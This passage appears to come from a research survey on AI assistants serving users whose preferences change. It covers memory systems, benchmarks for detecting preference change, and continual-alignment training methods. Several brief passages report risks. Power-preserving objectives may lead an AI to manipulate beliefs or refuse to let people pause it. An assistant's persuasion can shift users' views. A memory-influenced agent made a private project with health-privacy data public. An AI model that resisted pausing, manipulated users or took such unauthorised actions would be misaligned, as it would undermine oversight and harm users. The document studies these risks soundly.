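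The rule also assumes that a person's judgement in every reachable state of mind should count. A state is reachable if some policy has a nonzero probability of producing it, so converted Bob counts even if only manipulation could have created him. As AI systems get better at changing people, more states become reachable and each adds a veto, so the test should be hardest for the most persuasive systems to pass. That may be desirable, but it results from counting the judgements people would make after being manipulated. The rule also excludes wiser states that a person aspires to but can't reach. And because the model's cognitive states include moods, an assistant might have to be acceptable to someone even when they are at their hungriest.

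The authors assume the system fully knows each reward function and how it changes, which no real assistant does. Even with this knowledge, the system must still choose which self's preferences to follow, so better measurement alone would not settle the choice.

### Formal work since 2024

Later work has mostly changed the question. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* replaces the single influenced user with a population. Kanwal and Tran want to govern how preferences develop. They limit an AI system's influence relative to a baseline policy, so they too need a defensible baseline. Keswani and colleagues separate legitimate preference changes, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore, and conclude that the field still lacks methods for handling both.

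*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) focuses on the user's side of the interaction. In its model, a deliberate part of the user decides whether to engage with an item, an impulsive part determines for how long, and the algorithm maximises engagement. For example, a listener wants calm music for work but also loves a distracting singer. Suppose the singer holds the listener's attention for 30 minutes at a time and calm music for 10, and she always accepts calm music. The algorithm will switch to calm music only if she accepts the singer less than a third of the time, so she has to turn down songs she would enjoy now to get better recommendations later.

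Shirali proves that each type of user has a critical horizon. Users who look further ahead than this can steer the algorithm towards their interests, while the algorithm steers those who don't. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to indicate disinterest, shortens the horizon they need. Foresight therefore protects users, though it can be dangerous in an AI system. The model covers conflict within a person more than change, since it holds the user's interests fixed during each session. It also assumes that the deliberate part of the person is right, which Carroll and colleagues leave open.

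Another approach tries to avoid choosing between selves. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) propose that AI systems preserve and increase human power, meaning people's ability to attain a wide variety of goals. An assistant could keep Maren's options open without knowing whether she will still be religious in five years. It would also hesitate before irreversible steps and ask for confirmation. But both papers list possible side effects, including strategic manipulation of people's beliefs, refusing to let people pause the system, and shifting power between points in time. The last of these brings back the choice between selves, because someone has to decide how much of Maren's freedom at 31 to trade for her freedom at 60. Bob's conversion might also make no difference to the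 objective if he could pursue as many goals afterwards as before.

If each self is a separate party with its own reward function, combining those functions also raises technical problems. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) studies an agent that maximises the summed welfare of several parties who discount the future at different rates. Even when all the parties receive identical rewards, the best strategy may have to depend on more than the current situation. Suppose one party halves the value of each further step and another reduces it by a tenth. They start with equal weight, but five steps later the impatient one has about 5% of the total weight, so the best action in the same situation can differ. Restricting the agent to simpler strategies loses welfare, and deciding how well such strategies can do is NP-hard, which rules out a fast general method unless P =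 NP. The result applies only partly to one changing person, because the paper's parties all exist from the start, while an assistant can help to create the selves it will later serve.

Carroll and colleagues don't think an assistant has to wait for a correct objective. When people help friends, pupils and patients who are changing, they usually do so in ways that others accept, without any theory of whose preferences count. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could learn similarly acceptable trade-offs. They compare the situation to voting, which societies still use even though Arrow's theorem proves that no rule for combining rankings has every property one would want. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) applies Arrow's theorem to the different influences on a single person's decision, and people evidently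 still manage to decide.

The comparison supports a modest hope. A teacher who changes a pupil's ambitions works for a few years, has limited powers of persuasion, and is watched by parents and colleagues. These limits prevent much of the harm that a correct objective would otherwise have to prevent. An assistant that advises someone every day for decades would not have them unless its developer built them in.

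## Can assistants tell that a user has changed?

Unlike the AI systems in Carroll and colleagues' examples, a real assistant has only a record of what its user has said and done. From that record, it must infer that Maren's arthritis makes the hotel by the running path a poor choice, although she never mentioned hotels when she told it about the diagnosis. Researchers published several tests of this ability in 2026. Models did badly on most of them, but only partly because users change.

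### How a text memory works

An assistant can store its user model as text without changing its weights. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes four operations on such a memory, which are adding, updating, deleting and retrieving entries. After Maren's first trip, a language model reads the conversation and adds "likes hotels near a running path". As entries accumulate, it condenses them, for example by replacing a full account of a trip with one line about what she enjoyed. When she asks for a hotel in Lisbon, the system searches for entries that resemble the request and passes the closest ones to the model that writes the answer. A common search method turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

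Some systems skip the search and put every memory entry into the instructions that the model reads before the conversation starts. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup and describes it as the practice in production systems. Skipping the search avoids missing an entry, but the model has to judge which entries matter and which are out of date.

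Updating is the hardest of the four operations because a stored sentence contains no sign that it has expired. *PACMI* (2026) notes that a stale memory can remain highly relevant to a request, so a search for relevant entries will still find it. Deleting the memory may be wrong, since it can still be true of the past. If a physiotherapist asks about Maren's past exercise, the assistant needs the entry about running, so it should keep the entry and mark it as past.

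One proposed remedy is to let old entries fade. Lam and colleagues describe a rule that gives each entry the weight

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the time since the system last successfully retrieved the entry, $\eta$ sets how long fading takes and $\kappa$ sets the shape of the curve. The system archives or removes entries whose weight falls below a threshold. Suppose $\eta$ is 180 days, $\kappa$ is 1 and the threshold is 0.2. Maren books a flight every month, so the entry about early flights never falls below about 0.85, and it survives for years after her daughter's birth has made it wrong. The entry about the Easter donation falls to 0.13 between one Easter and the next, so the system drops it while she is still a believer. The rule measures how often the system uses an entry, and stale entries can be in constant use.

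### Forgetting, missing a change and overreaching

An assistant can fail Maren by forgetting something she said, such as that she is vegetarian. It can also remember everything and still miss a change, for example if it knows about both the running path and the arthritis but doesn't connect them. Or it can apply a preference where it doesn't belong, such as by choosing the cheapest child's car seat because she likes cheap flights. These failures need different remedies, and better memory directly fixes only the first.

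Forgetting is the easiest of these problems to fix. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave models a question, one relevant stored fact and up to 1,000 irrelevant ones. With all 1,000 irrelevant facts present, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash picked the relevant one about 94 to 95% of the time. A standard keyword search found it 21% of the time, and a small model that compares meanings found it 49% of the time. Capable models can therefore find a stated preference in a long list if they read all of it, though this takes far more computation than a search.

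### Six months of simulated conversation

Missed changes are harder to measure, because real conversations rarely show when someone's preferences changed. Li and colleagues therefore simulated the users in HorizonBench. For each of 360 invented people, a program generated a sequence of changing preferences, and language models wrote six months of conversations to match, averaging about 4,300 turns. Each life event had a 15% chance of changing two to five linked preferences, a probability based on the 13-week survey of real people. Users told the assistant about the event without stating their new preferences, though they sometimes expressed them in later conversations.

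One invented user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that she likes being comforted with stories and vivid images. Over the next two months, several events change her life, including a fire at the restaurant and a heritage award, and the program switches her preference to step-by-step plans. In December, she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a "confidence jolt". The right answer is a reply with three concrete steps. One wrong answer is a cinematic story about her walking to City Hall at dawn, which she would have liked in September.

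The benchmark has 4,245 such questions, each with five possible replies. The preference had changed in 59% of them and stayed the same in the other 41%. When the user had expressed the old preference earlier in the history, the wrong replies include one that suits it. Of the 25 models in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8% correct. Ten models scored below 20%, the score expected from random guessing.

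Those scores are low partly because of how Li and colleagues chose the questions. They started with 45,006 candidates, had five models answer each one without the user's history, and kept only the 9.4% that all five got wrong. This removes questions that a model could answer from the wording alone, but it also removes questions where an ordinary guess about people happens to be right, so a model that relies on such guesses can do worse than chance. When they instead kept questions that at least three of the five models got wrong, average accuracy rose by 11.9 percentage points, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. The 52.8% is therefore useful for comparing models, but it doesn't estimate how often an assistant would misjudge a real user.

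### How much of the failure is about change?

On average, the 25 models correctly answered 25.1% of HorizonBench's questions about changed preferences and 27.9% of those about unchanged ones, a gap of 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.2). Because the models also got 72% of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong, most of the benchmark's difficulty would remain if its users never changed.

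Li and colleagues put more weight on which wrong answers the models chose. If errors were spread evenly across the four wrong replies, 25% would land on the old preference, but the actual share was 29.2%. The average model gets about 75 of 100 questions about changed preferences wrong, so it would choose the old preference about 22 times instead of the 19 expected from an even spread, a real but small difference.

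The tendency of errors to go to the old preference also comes almost entirely from the conversations and questions written by one of three models. On the 981 questions written by OpenAI's o3, 38.2% of errors went to the old preference. The shares for the other two models were 25.7% and 24.6%, about what an even spread of errors would give. The accuracy gap between changed and unchanged preferences is more consistent, at 2.5 to 2.9 points for all three models, but it compares different questions, which may differ in difficulty for other reasons.

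A separate experiment gives much better evidence. For 200 questions, Li and colleagues cut the history down to the conversations that expressed the old preference, the one about the life event, and any later ones that expressed the new preference. This shortened the history from a typical 117,000 tokens (word fragments) to 5,300. They then had the user state her new preference outright in a single sentence added to the conversation about the event. They ran the experiment on two models newer than any in the main comparison.

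| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full six-month history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| The model's own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing nearly all the irrelevant text didn't help either model, so the main problem can't be that they lose the relevant facts in a long history. The added sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. The rest of the question stayed the same, so the gain came from telling the models something they had failed to work out.

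The control tests make this convincing for GPT-6 Astra and doubtful for Gemini 4 Argon. On 195 of the questions, the researchers also tried adding a similar sentence about clearing out an email inbox. It made no difference to GPT-6 Astra's score but raised Gemini 4 Argon's by 4.6 points. Compared with that control, stating the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 21 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by less than 6. When the added sentence conveyed the new preference without naming it, Gemini 4 Argon scored only 2 points higher than with the inbox sentence.

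GPT-6 Astra also got about half the questions wrong after the user had stated her preference in plain words. At that point the model didn't have to infer a change, only recognise which of five replies suited a preference it had just read. This should have been feasible, because it identified the intended preference behind 82% of replies when it read them one at a time. Some of its errors therefore came from failing to act on a known preference.

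Three people checked whether 60 of the questions had fair answers, and a majority chose the intended new preference in 86.7% of cases. But they had been told which preference was at issue, what it used to be and which conversation to read, so they could rule out the old value and reason forward from the event. Their success supports the claim that the events imply the new preferences, but it is weak evidence that a friend who had followed all six months would have noticed the change. On the 42 clearest questions, where all three checkers chose the intended answer, the newest models differed widely. With the full history, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% and GPT-6 Astra 33.3%.

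The simulated users also talk about a narrow part of life. Li and colleagues based the occasions for conversation on data about AI chatbots: 26% are for emotional support, 26% for storytelling and 22% for romance. The benchmark therefore leans towards preferences about how an assistant should talk. These may be harder to infer than practical needs. For example, an assistant may find it easier to infer that a new mother needs later flights than to infer which metaphors a bereaved person would like.

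### Why searching the history misses the life event

Many memory systems search the conversation history and give the model only what they find. Li and colleagues tested this on the questions about changed preferences by replacing the full history with ten turns, chosen by matching words, by similarity of meaning or by recency. All five models did worse. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%.

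Maren's case shows the cause. Her request for a hotel in Lisbon resembles the old conversation in which she asked for a hotel near a running path, but has little in common with the one in which she described stiff fingers and a blood test. A search by resemblance therefore finds the old preference and misses the event that changed it. The HorizonBench records confirm this pattern, as the word-matching search retrieved the life-event conversation for only 18.5% of questions, slightly less than the 22.1% expected from a random draw of the same size.

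A memory system that reads each conversation as it arrives could avoid the problem, because it might revise the entry about hotels as soon as the diagnosis comes up. Mem0, a widely used system that works this way, scored 19.9% with GPT-4.1 answering, compared with 19.3% for GPT-4.1 reading the full history. Both scores are about what guessing would produce, so the test could hardly have shown whether the stored memories were any good.

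The note-taking test used stronger models. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon read only the relevant conversations, wrote up to 400 words of notes and answered from those. They had instructions to record any preference that had changed, and why. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and by 16 for Gemini 4 Argon, and Gemini 4 Argon chose the old preference more often than before. A likely reason is that a model has to choose what to note before it sees the user's later question. The note "Diagnosed with arthritis" helps only if the model that reads it years later works out what the diagnosis means for running paths, which the note doesn't state.

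### Other tests of changing users

The other benchmarks differ in where their histories come from and what a model must do with them. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains scenarios in which a later remark implicitly undermines an earlier one. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has models carry out deliveries, bookings and other errands for users whose preferences appear, disappear or shift between errands. One task from Xiao and colleagues is to revise a stored list of memories after a new conversation. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) has models estimate a user's opinions over 10 to 50 sessions.

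| Benchmark | Users and histories | Task | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonBench | 360 simulated users, six months each | Pick the reply that fits the current preference | 52.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| STALE | 400 invented conflicts in histories of up to 150,000 tokens | Recognise that an earlier fact no longer holds, and act on it | 55.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| VitaBench 2.0 | 56 simulated users with over 2,000 preferences | Complete an errand the way the user would want | 50.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
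| AlpsBench | 2,500 real chat histories, with GPT-5.2 writing the new conversations | Produce the corrected list of memories | 0.78 out of 1 (GPT-5.2) |
| BeliefShift | 2,400 partly synthetic series of sessions | Estimate the user's views after new evidence | 0.83 out of 1 (GPT-4o) |

STALE shows most clearly where models go wrong. In one scenario, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. Chao and colleagues then test the model with three requests. The first asks directly whether the user still cycles to work. The second assumes the old fact still holds and asks for a bike maintenance plan, "since the user rides a bike every day". The third asks only for a commute plan for the week.

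Gemini 3.1 Pro's results depended heavily on the request. When the later remark concerned the same fact as the earlier one, such as setting up utilities in a new city after living elsewhere, the model answered 92% of direct questions correctly. It adapted its plans in 71% of ordinary requests but resisted only 30% of requests that assumed the old fact. When a change in one part of life affected another, as with the leg and the commute, the figures were 69%, 55% and 14%. A model can therefore correctly identify a preference as outdated in response to a direct question, yet still act on it in other requests.

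Some of the benchmark's expected answers are debatable. In one example, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the assistant is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland. A holiday in Arizona would explain this equally well. A broken leg heals, so the assistant should suspend the entry about cycling for a few months rather than erase it. A user who asks for a maintenance plan after breaking a leg may be looking forward to riding again. In such cases, an assistant might reasonably ask the user before changing anything.

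Chao and colleagues also examined the internals of LightMem, the best of the existing memory systems they tested. For the direct and loaded requests, it retrieved the new information 77.5% of the time. But when that information first arrived, LightMem had marked only 3.3% of the old entries it recalled as needing an update. Both the old and new entries then remained in memory, and the old entry usually ranked first in later searches.

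Their prototype, CUPMEM, checks for conflicts when new information comes in. It looks up the entries that the information might affect, including those about other parts of the user's life, and marks each as still valid, stale, replaced or unknown. "Unknown" is useful because new information can cast doubt on an old preference without revealing the new one. The prototype raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, higher than any plain model's. But nearly all of its advantage over Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from rejecting false assumptions. On ordinary requests, which are most of what users ask, it scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini's 71% and 55%. The two systems use different underlying models, so the prototype might do much better if built on a stronger one.

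Results on AlpsBench seem more encouraging. GPT-5.2 scored 0.78 on updating memories, on a measure that combines how many of its entries were right with how many of the right entries it included. When two trained people did the same task independently, their agreement on a similar measure was only 0.84, so the best model was already close to human agreement, though Xiao and colleagues describe its score as a ceiling that even the strongest models hit. The task is easier than the one Maren's assistant would face, because the instructions told the model to update its memory and the new conversation gave it a specific reason to. GPT-5.2 also wrote those conversations, which may have helped its score.

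VitaBench 2.0 suggests that assistants can have the right information about a user's preferences and still fail to act on it. The Claude models averaged 46.0% when they had to infer preferences from the full history and only 51.2% when Chen and colleagues gave them the correct ones. The models often picked highly rated or popular options instead of using the information they had about the user. The main scores combine changed and unchanged preferences, so they don't separately measure failures to update. Scores fell as users moved through their sequence of errands, but the histories also got longer, which could explain the drop.

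The benchmark also suggests that a written memory hurts less consistently than is commonly believed. Chen and colleagues report that most models did worse with memory than with the full history, but in their results, a memory that the model manages for itself lowered the score in 13 of the 27 set-ups and raised it in 14. The six strongest set-ups all scored lower with this memory, and most of the gains were in weaker ones. This may be because condensing the history helps models that handle long texts badly but removes details that models able to read everything would have used.

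BeliefShift tries to distinguish users who change their minds because of new evidence from users whose views shift because the assistant keeps nudging them, a distinction the other tests leave out. Myakala and colleagues tested models from 2024 and concluded that those that follow real changes well are poor at resisting drift, but the evidence for this trade-off is weak. With access to earlier sessions, GPT-4o fits the pattern. It scored highest for tracking changes and among the lowest for resisting drift. But among the other six models, those that tracked changes better mostly resisted drift better too.

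The drift score is also hard to interpret. For sessions without new evidence, it is one minus the similarity between the direction in which the model's estimate moved and the direction in which the user's view moved. If the user's view did not change, the similarity is zero and every model gets a perfect score. If it did change, a model that followed the change exactly gets the worst score, so the measure may have penalised GPT-4o for being accurate. The conversations were also written in advance, so the models being tested could not influence the users' views.

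### From a passing remark to a standing rule

An assistant's record of a user can change even when the user hasn't. Suppose Maren says, "I don't mind an early start if it saves a lot." A model stores this as "doesn't mind early flights to save money". At the next clean-up it becomes "prefers early, cheap flights", and later "always book the cheapest flight". Each version is a fair shortening of the one before, but together they turn a mild concession into an order. The drift goes uncorrected because each rewrite starts from the last summary and the original remark is gone. If a qualification such as "if it saves a lot" had a 90% chance of surviving each monthly rewrite, it would have a 28% chance of lasting a year.

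Lam and colleagues call such gradual distortion *semantic drift* and list it among the main risks of memories that rewrite themselves. *PACMI* likewise warns that repeated rewriting can introduce errors. Both warnings give reasons to expect the problem, but neither includes a measurement of how fast a mild preference becomes a strong one in practice. The closest observation comes from Dabas and colleagues, who fed personal anecdotes to three memory systems through simulated conversations. The systems frequently dropped the context and stored a preference as a general instruction. They did this when first storing the memory, before any rewriting.

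For an assistant that serves someone for years, an exaggerated entry is also harder to remove once it is out of date. One contrary choice is enough to cast doubt on "doesn't mind early flights to save money", but the same choice looks like an exception to "always book the cheapest flight". If the user's own words were stored with their date next to each summary, a later model could check the summary against them. Lam and colleagues similarly propose checking changes for consistency before they enter long-term storage.

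### Preferences in the wrong place

An assistant can apply a general rule in its memory to decisions the user never had in mind. Dabas and colleagues studied this in agents that act through software tools, where a preference can alter a setting without the user seeing it. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to merge a large product catalogue into a live system with a tool that offers a quick check or a thorough one. The agent may wrongly pick the quick check because of the user's reading habit.

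The researchers wrote 105 scenarios of this kind, covering five personal tendencies, such as impatience or thrift, and seven professional fields. They ran each one with no memories, with neutral memories and with memories that expressed the tendency. They measured the share of important settings for which the agent chose a worse value than it did without memories. Across the eight models, neutral memories worsened 5 to 12% of these settings, while memories that expressed the irrelevant tendency worsened 38 to 83%.

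These figures describe a worst case. A language model revised each scenario over four rounds to make the effect as strong as possible, and some memories ended up sharing words with the settings they influenced. When Dabas and colleagues swapped in memories from other scenarios to remove this overlap, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of the effect but GPT-5.4 kept only 41%. They acknowledge that nobody knows how often the problem arises in ordinary use, but they did find it in a test on copies of public tools. There, a memory that the user was relaxed about risk led an agent to make a private code project public, although it contained software subject to health-privacy law.

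Assistants can also mistake role-play for facts about the user. Xiao and colleagues tested whether models could tell the two apart, for example whether they left a character's schooling out of the user's CV. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 26% of cases without a memory system, and all seven memory systems built on it did worse, scoring 14% to 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 84% without a memory system, so not all models have this weakness.

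Telling the model to ignore irrelevant memories helped only partly. For GPT-5.4, the share of worsened settings fell from 50% to 33%, compared with 7% for neutral memories. Dabas and colleagues also tried a filter that removes irrelevant memories before the agent sees them. It worked perfectly on their own scenarios, where personal and professional life never overlap. On 50 harder cases, it let through 10% of the irrelevant memories and removed 39% of the relevant ones. Recognising the relevant memories in these cases took some reasoning, for example that a follower of the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics will probably want vegetarian meals. Linking a diagnosis to a choice of hotel takes the same kind of reasoning, so a filter that stops Maren's thrift from affecting the choice of car seat may also remove the one entry from which the assistant could have worked out that it should stop booking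 hotels near running paths.

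## Can a model be retrained repeatedly without losing earlier alignment?

An assistant can also store what it has learned about Maren in the model's weights, so it doesn't need to search or filter for her preferences when it writes. It can correct one line of a text memory without changing the rest, but the same weights help produce everything the model writes. Training that makes Maren's condolence letters gentler may therefore also soften the work emails she likes blunt.

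### How new training overwrites old

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines *catastrophic forgetting* as a sharp fall in a model's performance on earlier tasks after it trains on new ones. A model with three weights, $u$, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show this. The bluntness of its work emails is $u + a$ and the bluntness of its condolence letters is $u + b$, so $u$ affects both. All three start at zero. Maren, a user, wants a bluntness of 2 in her emails and −2 in her letters.

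The developer trains on emails first. Gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, raises $u$ and $a$ to 1 each, so the output for emails reaches 2. The output for letters rises to 1 because it also depends on $u$. Training on letters alone then lowers $u + b$ by 3, taking 1.5 from each weight. This brings the output for letters to −2, but it also lowers the output for emails from 2 to 0.5, even though the second dataset contained no emails.

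The model could have satisfied both preferences exactly with $u = 0$, $a = 2$ and $b = -2$. The developer could have reached that point by mixing some old email examples into the second round of training (*replay*). Another remedy is to penalise changes to the weights. If the squared changes are weighted equally with the squared error on the letters, training stops with the letters at −1 and the emails at 1, so each preference is half met. A well-known refinement, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), more heavily penalises changes to weights that mattered to the earlier task. Since $b$ had no effect on emails, it can move freely to −3, which meets both preferences in full.

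These remedies assume that Maren still wants blunt emails. If she has changed her mind about them, the same methods protect a stale preference.

### The objective for continual alignment

Chen and colleagues write the general aim as a loss to minimise:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{(t)}_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{<t}) - \gamma\,\mathcal{M}_{<t}$$

The first term measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ fits the preferences from the current period $t$. The second, $\mathcal{R}$, measures how far its behaviour $\pi_\theta$ has moved from that of its earlier aligned versions $\pi_{<t}$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that change is penalised. The optional third term, $\mathcal{M}_{<t}$, is subtracted from the loss to reward the use of stored traces of past preferences.

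Each method fills in the formula's terms differently. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), for example, treats a model's safety training as the first task and a user's own data as the second. In the method that worked best, the developer stores some unsafe prompts together with the safe model's raw output scores, then penalises the retrained model for departing from those scores. Across three user tasks and three model families, models retrained with continual-learning methods complied with harmful requests less often than models given ordinary fine-tuning. The experiments cover only one round of user data, but an assistant for Maren might need hundreds.

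A harder problem for a changing user is that $\lambda$ penalises all changes equally. Chen and colleagues distinguish *alignment forgetting*, where good behaviour degrades, from *alignment conflict*, where two standards are incompatible, and find that most methods address only the first. Maren's assistant should not forget to keep her meals vegetarian, but it should drop its old behaviour for her Easter donation. A penalty that protects both behaviours equally will get one of them wrong.

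### LifeAlign step by step

*LifeAlign* builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Let $g(y)$ be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to give answer $y$ than a fixed reference model is. For each pair, DPO computes

$$r = \beta\,\big(g(y^p) - g(y^d)\big)$$

which shows how far the model has come to favour the preferred answer $y^p$ over the rejected answer $y^d$, with $\beta$ setting the scale. DPO minimises $-\log \sigma(r)$, where $\sigma(r) = 1/(1+e^{-r})$ serves as the model's confidence in the preferred answer. LifeAlign changes this procedure in five steps.

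1. It multiplies the DPO loss by $(1-\sigma(r))^2$, so that training concentrates on pairs the model gets wrong. A pair with 90% confidence pulls on $r$ with about 3% of its usual force, and a pair at 50% with about 60%.
2. It mixes new pairs with a buffer of old ones. After each task, a random 20% of the new data enters the buffer, and the oldest examples leave if it is full.
3. It trains only a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's frozen weights. It then splits each matrix of changes into components and keeps the largest ones, up to 90% of the total squared size, on the assumption that the rest is noise.
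4. It finds the part of the update that lies along directions earlier updates have used, and halves it. The part in new directions stays whole.
5. It adds the result to the model's weights and keeps a copy for step 4 of the next task.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on six datasets in turn, covering instruction following, a comparison of human and ChatGPT answers, harmlessness, helpfulness, safety and truthfulness. Another language model judged Qwen's answers. In the table below, "change" is how much the score on earlier tasks rose or fell, on average, from just after the model learned each task to the end of training.

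| Method | Protection for earlier tasks | Final score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential training | None | 39.7 | −9.2 |
| L2P | Learned prompts kept apart | 34.0 | +3.3 |
| GEM | Stored examples constrain updates | 45.2 | −10.5 |
| CPPO | Reweights training samples | 46.1 | −10.2 |
| EWC | Penalty on changing important weights | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| O-LoRA | A separate set of directions for each task | 48.7 | −18.3 |
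| Experience replay | Old examples mixed in | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | The five steps above | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| All six tasks at once | Not needed | 57.0 | n/a |

LifeAlign matched a model that had all the data from the start, which is a strong result for sequential training. L2P's row shows why a lack of forgetting is not enough, since a model can avoid forgetting by learning little. LifeAlign's advantage over plain replay depends heavily on the starting model. It was 8.3 points on Qwen, 3.5 on Llama and 0.7 on Mistral, where LifeAlign also lost 1.7 points on earlier tasks. On Qwen, adding only the new loss to plain replay gained 2.7 points, and adding only the memory consolidation in steps 3 to 5 gained 6.5.

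LifeAlign's six tasks are domains and types of preference rather than periods in one person's life, and the method succeeds if the model retains all of them. A user who changes her mind needs the model to drop a preference it learned earlier, and two parts of the design would slow that down.

Suppose Maren now wants gentle work emails. Her new data contain 100 pairs that favour gentle wording, and the buffer contains 20 old pairs that favour blunt wording. If the model treats all 120 pairs as the same comparison, ordinary DPO converges to 83% confidence in the gentle version. LifeAlign's loss converges to about 65% because it gives the most weight to the pairs the model gets wrong, which are now mostly the outdated ones.

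Step 4 has a similar effect because it halves the part of a new update that overlaps with earlier ones, whether that part reinforces or reverses them. If the first update moved two weights by (4, 0) and training on the new data would move them by (−4, 3), LifeAlign applies (−2, 3). The total is then (2, 3), so half of the old preference remains. A developer could fix this by deleting outdated pairs and past updates from storage, but would first have to know which preferences had changed.

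### Continue, restart or extrapolate

*ProgressGym*, from 2024, compared rules for choosing the starting point and the target of each round of retraining. Its simulated humans were language models, each trained on texts from one century between the 13th and the 21st, so it concerns the values of populations. At each step, the AI system received preferences from the next century's model. It could continue from the last model or restart from the original, and in either case it could train on the preferences it had received or extrapolate by training on a forecast of future ones.

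The scores below measure how closely the system matched the simulated humans on 19 dimensions of morality and worldview. The "following" score compares the system with humans of the current century, and the "predicting" score gives extra weight to later centuries. The extrapolation is the second-order version, the more elaborate of the two tested.

| Update rule | Following, DPO | Following, RLHF | Predicting, DPO | Predicting, RLHF |
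|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue from the last model | 7.03 | 3.58 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Restart from the original | 6.91 | 4.28 | 31.3 | 16.8 |
| Extrapolate, continuing | 6.68 | 2.55 | 30.1 | 18.1 |
| Extrapolate, restarting | 6.62 | 6.75 | 29.8 | 29.5 |

With DPO, extrapolation did slightly worse than following, even at predicting. With RLHF, extrapolating from the original model did best on both tests. The researchers attribute this to its stability, since some other RLHF runs damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. They call the results exploratory and acknowledge that their historical models reflect real trends in values only to a limited extent. The results are weak evidence about which rule is best, but they show that it is possible to restart from the original model without hurting performance much.

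Extrapolating preferences is riskier for one person than for a population. Suppose Maren's true preference stays fixed and an assistant measures it twice, with independent errors of the same size. A straight-line forecast doubles the latest measurement and subtracts the earlier one, so its error variance is five times that of the latest measurement alone. Averaging over thousands of people removes most of this noise from a population forecast, but a forecast for Maren alone can't be improved this way.

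Even an accurate trend can end abruptly. In year two, Maren's record showed growing interest in management, and a forecast would have put her in charge of a department just as she was learning that she disliked the work. A few missed Sundays after her daughter's birth could lead an assistant to predict, years too early, that she would leave the church. If it then stopped drafting the Easter donation, it would be acting on values she did not hold and might never hold. Forecasting her circumstances is much safer. An assistant can prepare for a child to start school at a certain age while still relying on the values Maren last expressed.

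### Giving recent data more weight

A more cautious approach is to aim at the present and discount old evidence. In *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), Son, Bankes and colleagues propose non-stationary DPO, which multiplies the loss on each comparison by a factor that shrinks with its age:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i -\gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma(r_i)$$

Here $T$ is the present, $t_i$ is when the person made comparison $i$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO.

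In the earlier example of 200 flight comparisons from year one and ten from year five, Maren's share of early flights fell from 80% to 20%, but a model fit to the pooled data estimates it at 77%. Discounting older data with a monthly $\gamma$ of 0.95 lowers the estimate to 58%, and a $\gamma$ of 0.9 lowers it to 27%, close to her current 20%. But a $\gamma$ of 0.9 also reduces a preference she expressed once, four years ago, to less than 1% of its original weight, even if it still holds, as a preference for vegetarian food might.

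Son and colleagues tested non-stationary DPO on Llama 2 with simulated drift. In one dataset, the labels came from one reward model before a certain date and from another afterwards. When the switch was recent and affected most pairs, the method predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary DPO. In another dataset, the labels moved gradually from American survey answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, and the method's accuracy was above 60%, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. It did no worse than ordinary DPO when preferences stayed the same. All these datasets had plenty of examples and one overall drift, the conditions that best suit a single discount.

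In their theory, the recommended $\gamma$ depends on a limit on how far preferences can have drifted in total. The analysis takes this limit as given, but nobody knows it for an individual. Halving the guaranteed error also takes sixteen times as much data, compared with four times in standard results for fixed preferences.

### Separate weights for each user

The methods described so far update one model, but a developer can also freeze the shared model and give each user a small adapter. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network that reads a user's latest interactions, updates a fixed-size summary of that user, and turns the summary into a LoRA adapter. Storage per user stays at 8.7 MB, however long the history. The system keeps a running total of how much worse the personalised model predicts new responses than the shared model does, and updates only when the total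 passes a threshold rather than after every batch.

In their clearest test of changed preferences, simulated users liked or disliked four film genres. A second batch of ratings reversed some of these preferences, confirmed others and left the rest out.

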